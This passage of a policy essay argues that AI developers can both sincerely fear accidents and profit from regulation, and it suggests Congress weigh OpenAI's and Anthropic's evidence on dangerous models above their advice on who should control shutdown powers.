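A company can have both motives. In the example of the two developers, a rule that bound both left each $40 million better off, so a company that sincerely feared an accident could support regulation and also profit from it. It would still prefer the version that cost it least. OpenAI and Anthropic behaved roughly this way in 2026, which suggests that Congress should give more weight to their evidence about dangerous models than to their advice on who should have the power to stop one.
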